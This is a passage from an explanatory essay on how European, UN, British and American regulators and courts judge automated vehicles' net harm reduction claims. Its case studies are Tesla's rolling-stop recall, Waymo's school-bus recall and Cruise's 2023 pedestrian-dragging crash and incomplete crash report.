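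This is close to Frick's view that an unknown victim's chances matter at the time of the decision, and it has the same difficulty with groups. An engineer may know that one braking setting protects passengers but puts pedestrians at greater risk, without knowing which pedestrians it will kill. Rule 9 suggests that the pedestrians should come first, but the commission doesn't explain how many passengers' deaths would be acceptable to protect them.

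The rules also give developers some support, since under Rule 6 introducing automated driving may be ethically required if it would prevent harm. In August 2017, the German government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Koopman and Widen report that German carmakers have since treated a positive risk balance as their main guide to acceptable safety.

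### European and United Nations rules

Experts advising the European Commission went further in 2020. According to Koopman and Widen's summary of their report, the experts held that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls. They also wanted automated cars to drive in ways that reduce existing inequalities in risk. They would object to the driverless cars in the earlier example, which saved a net 450 lives a year but raised pedestrians' risk by half.

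The binding European rules are more favorable to a developer whose cars reduce overall risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. On a natural reading, the cars in the pedestrian example would not pose an unreasonable risk, because the overall risk has fallen.

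The comparison has to match a car's operational design domain (ODD), the engineers' term for the conditions it is designed for, such as particular roads and weather. This requirement guards against what Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, calls the "ODD fallacy", the assumption that a car able to drive itself in one environment can do so in others. A company couldn't use its record in sunny Phoenix to justify driving in a Finnish winter.

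To be approved, the cars must also obey traffic rules, and their makers may not program them to give more weight to the lives of people inside than to those of people outside. The regulation also sets specific tests. In one, a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who is crossing at walking pace. A car that failed this test would not be approved, even if it prevented more crashes on highways.

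The European Commission also suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, about a quarter of the American death rate that Koopman and Widen give. The target covers only deaths. It is indicative, and makers may use another measure if they can justify it. While the rules were still in draft, the European Transport Safety Council asked for a stricter standard than current accident rates and for serious injuries to count as well.

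A company would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to be 95% confident that a new car meets this target. European rules generally limit each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. A company that registered the maximum every January and ran each car for ten hours a day would need almost three years without a death. Authorities therefore have to approve the cars before anyone can prove that they meet the target. They rely on simulations, track tests and audits of how the company manages safety, then on reports from the road. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit for cars that park themselves, which move very slowly, but left the definition of unreasonable risk unchanged.

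A United Nations (2020) regulation on systems that keep a car in its lane has been in force since January 2021. In June 2026 a UN forum approved much broader rules for cars that do all the driving. Makers would have to show that a car poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from July 30 to object to the regulation, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027, though UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month.

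The forum also worked on a parallel text for countries that don't approve cars before sale, including the United States. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft. A maker would present a "safety case" instead of meeting a numerical threshold. A safety case is an organised argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable, and the evidence could include crash statistics. But the draft also requires that an automated car's driving "shall not cause a collision", and a low crash rate doesn't excuse a collision that the car has caused. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law.

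### Careful drivers and better roads in Britain

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets two baselines. It requires the government to write safety principles which aim to ensure that the safety of automated vehicles is "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and that "road safety in Great Britain will be better" than it would be without them.

A service can achieve either aim without the other. The imaginary taxi service saves ten lives a year on balance, but it causes 30 more deaths than careful drivers would over the same distance. A different service might match careful drivers, with 50 deaths over that distance, but draw all its passengers from buses and trains, where their travel would have caused 20 deaths. That service would make the roads more dangerous, adding 30 deaths a year.

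These calculations illustrate the aims, and officials won't necessarily do them for each company. But the Act makes it hard for a developer to rely only on whichever comparison suits it.

An automated vehicle has to be able to travel both "safely" and "legally", where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. If an approved vehicle commits even one offence, the transport secretary may suspend or withdraw its approval. Because the transport secretary has discretion, a company could still cite its overall record when asking for leniency.

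None of this is in use yet, because the government can't approve any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament accept the safety principles. The government published a draft in June 2026. The consultation on the draft ran until September 9, and the final version should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

The consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains why the ten draft principles contain no numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in crashes. Britain has too few driverless cars to produce meaningful statistics, and police crash records are unreliable in some areas. Crash figures are also available only after the cars are on the road, which is too late to help decide whether to allow them there.

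Under one approach, officials would judge how a car behaves, for example whether it anticipates hazards and interacts safely with cyclists. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar one. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

An examiner can assess a car's behaviour before anyone has died, which is an advantage over waiting for crash figures. But the British government assumes that cars which drive like careful people will crash as rarely as careful people do, and this may be wrong. A car could satisfy an examiner on an ordinary day and still drive into a flooded road, as Waymo's recall showed. The Act requires a yearly report on how approved vehicles perform, which could expose such a mistake later.

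If companies compare their cars with human drivers, the draft sets conditions that most published safety claims don't meet. The comparison must use similar places and circumstances, and British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Waymo's main figures compare its cars with average American drivers. The consultation cites these figures as encouraging, but notes that they come from one company and may not apply to others or to Britain.

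The draft is less strict about risk transfer than the European experts are. The consultation says better road safety overall shouldn't come at the expense of any group, but the principle itself rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in a group's risk. A rise in pedestrians' yearly risk from 100 deaths per million to 150 might well be disproportionate, while a rise to 105 might not be, although the European experts would object to both.

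### One defect in American law

In the United States, companies certify their own cars and sell them without prior approval. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can then demand a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, deaths or injuries. The European regulation also uses the phrase "unreasonable risk", but it compares the whole car with a human driver, whereas American recall law applies the phrase to a defect.

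In 1975 an appeal court explained what counts as a defect, in a case about wheels on roughly 200,000 General Motors pickup trucks. Some of the wheels had broken, and the company blamed owners for overloading their trucks. The court held that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation", including failures caused by misuse the maker could have foreseen. How many failures are significant depends on how often similar parts fail and how important the part is to safety. The government didn't have to prove that the trucks were more dangerous overall than other trucks, so excellent brakes would not have excused a wheel that broke.

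The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars prevents 100 deaths a year but has a fault that causes two. Fixing the fault keeps the benefit and saves two more people a year, so the 100 lives saved are no reason to leave the fault in place. They would matter if the only remedy were to take the cars off the road for three months, because that would allow about 25 deaths in order to prevent, on average, half a death. But an American recall doesn't usually require owners to stop driving, and a company can often send every car a software repair within days.

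Tesla's recall in early 2022 went further than the ruling about wheels, because the cars were working as designed. Tesla had programmed about 54,000 cars running its test version of Full Self-Driving to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, but only at junctions where every road had a stop sign and the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, but after meeting with NHTSA it agreed to turn the feature off.

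A full stop protects people whom a driver has failed to notice, such as a child behind a parked van. Tesla's cars rolled through a junction only if their sensors had found it clear, so they gave up this protection when the sensors were wrong. That weakens the defence Tesla could have offered, that human drivers make rolling stops every day and rarely hurt anyone. Koopman and Widen argue that companies which think a traffic law is too strict should try to change it instead of programming cars to break it, and they cite Tesla's recall as a sign that regulators agree. Because Tesla agreed to the recall, no court decided whether the rolling stops were an unreasonable risk.

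Waymo had much better evidence of overall safety than Tesla, but its cars were passing stopped school buses, which American drivers generally may not do while children are getting on or off. In September 2025 someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin then reported 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year, including one that happened while a student was still in the road.

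In December, Waymo announced a recall of about 3,000 cars. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed to the company's low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians but accepted that its cars should behave better around buses. The school district reported further violations after Waymo changed its software. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, opened its own investigation.

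The violations that led to the recall injured nobody, so they didn't affect Waymo's injury figures. A regulator that waited for those figures to get worse would have acted only after cars had hit children. The opposite risk is that a frightening video draws attention to a fault that kills fewer people than a less dramatic one. But Waymo could work on this fault while keeping its taxis on the road, so it didn't have to give up any lives they saved elsewhere.

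### Cruise's driving and its honesty

Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, used the net harm reduction argument more bluntly than Waymo did. In the spring of 2023 it said that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than comparable human drivers over their first million driverless miles. That July it bought full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". In August a California commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated.

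On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The day after the crash, Cruise showed a video of it to officials from the Department of Motor Vehicles. The department said the video had ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise hadn't mentioned the dragging. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video at the meeting. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video but had internet problems, and that they knew about the dragging but hadn't described it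 aloud. The firm criticised Cruise's leaders and their hostile attitude to regulators, but didn't find that the leaders had set out to mislead officials.

On October 24, 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and posed an unreasonable risk. It also said that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later.

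Of the findings, a good overall record might seem to answer only the one about safety. Cruise's cars pulled over after a crash because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another one. That may be a sensible rule on average, but this car had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and hadn't detected the woman underneath it. When Cruise recalled 950 cars in November, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be between 3 and 27 such crashes over the 271 million miles in Waymo's latest figures. Total injuries could still fall by a large amount despite those crashes, but a car can check for a person underneath it and still pull over after other crashes.

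Whether a company reported a crash candidly does not depend on how many lives its cars save. In 2024 Cruise was penalised for how it had reported a crash, not for how its car had driven. It agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle NHTSA's complaint that its reports had not mentioned that the car dragged a pedestrian, and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report.

A company's candour affects whether its claim of lives saved is credible, because premise 1, that total harm is lower with the release than without it, depends heavily on data that companies collect about their own cars. If a company leaves the worst part of a crash out of its report, a regulator has good reason to doubt its summary of a million miles of driving. Even so, the incomplete report didn't prove that Cruise's 54% figure was false.

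Cruise resumed some driving in 2024 with people behind the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding its taxi business that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash badly damaged the company, but it may not have been the only reason for the closure. The crash also partly supported Cruise's advertisement, since a human driver hit the woman first and fled.

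### Does a safer fleet excuse a negligent act?

Regulators decide whether driverless cars may stay on the road, and courts decide what a company owes the people its cars injure. Koopman and Widen argue that saving a thousand lives does not excuse even one negligent act. In one of their examples, a driverless car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a marked crossing while its owner sleeps. A human driver who ran the light would almost certainly be negligent, even after 40 years of perfect driving. Koopman and Widen think the law should judge the computer's driving by the same standard and hold the manufacturer responsible.

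Koopman and Widen also warn that blaming the other driver can hide a driverless car's bad driving. In a case based on a real robotaxi crash, a driverless car turns left at night in front of a speeding driver, then stops in that driver's lane. The company wants to leave the crash out of its safety record because the other driver was more at fault. Koopman and Widen reply that a good driver would have waited. They would require companies to show that their cars have both fewer total crashes and fewer at-fault crashes than human drivers.

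The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld gave fleet performance a much larger role in a 2017 proposal. The same software drives every car in a fleet, so he treats the fleet's record as evidence about whether the design is reasonably safe. If testing showed that the cars were at least twice as safe as ordinary ones, and the maker had warned people about the remaining risk, the maker wouldn't be liable just because a properly working car had failed to avoid a crash. It would still be liable if the car malfunctioned, or if the design put customers' safety ahead of bystanders'.

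Geistfeld's approach makes most sense when every available design has victims. Suppose that making cars brake more readily for faint shapes in the road would save three pedestrians a year, but the extra false alarms would cause five deaths in rear-end crashes. A pedestrian killed because the maker chose the less sensitive setting isn't obviously a victim of negligence. Asking what a careful human would have done doesn't help much, because human drivers don't choose a braking threshold for a whole fleet.

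Ignoring the red light is different because it makes no one safer. Geistfeld could call that a malfunction and let the family be compensated, so the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. But software that learns from examples can misjudge a traffic light even when no part of it is broken. Geistfeld's limit would give companies very little protection if a court called every such misjudgment a malfunction, but if it called none of them malfunctions, the family could lose compensation they would have received had a person been driving.

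A safer fleet already saves money under the ordinary rules because it has fewer crashes. Suppose human drivers would cause 1,000 injury claims costing $100,000 each, or $100 million in total. With 82% fewer claims, the fleet's total would be $18 million. Even if each claim against the company cost five times as much, the total would be $90 million, still less than for human drivers.

A company might object that it can't plan around awards as large and unpredictable as the $243 million in the Autopilot case, but that is a better argument for limiting punitive damages than for denying compensation to someone hit on a crossing. Koopman and Widen accept that a driver's history can affect the penalty, though not whether the driver was at fault, and a court could treat a fleet's record the same way. They also recognise that lawmakers could replace the ordinary liability rules for automated cars.

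Koopman and Widen's comparison with human drivers has a weakness. A drunk driver is to blame for driving drunk, while a company may have tested its software very carefully before the software misjudged a traffic light. Koopman and Widen would still hold the company responsible, which makes sense if the purpose is to compensate the victim. But the company's responsibility doesn't show that its engineers acted badly. To decide that, a court would have to look at what they knew and what they could have fixed.
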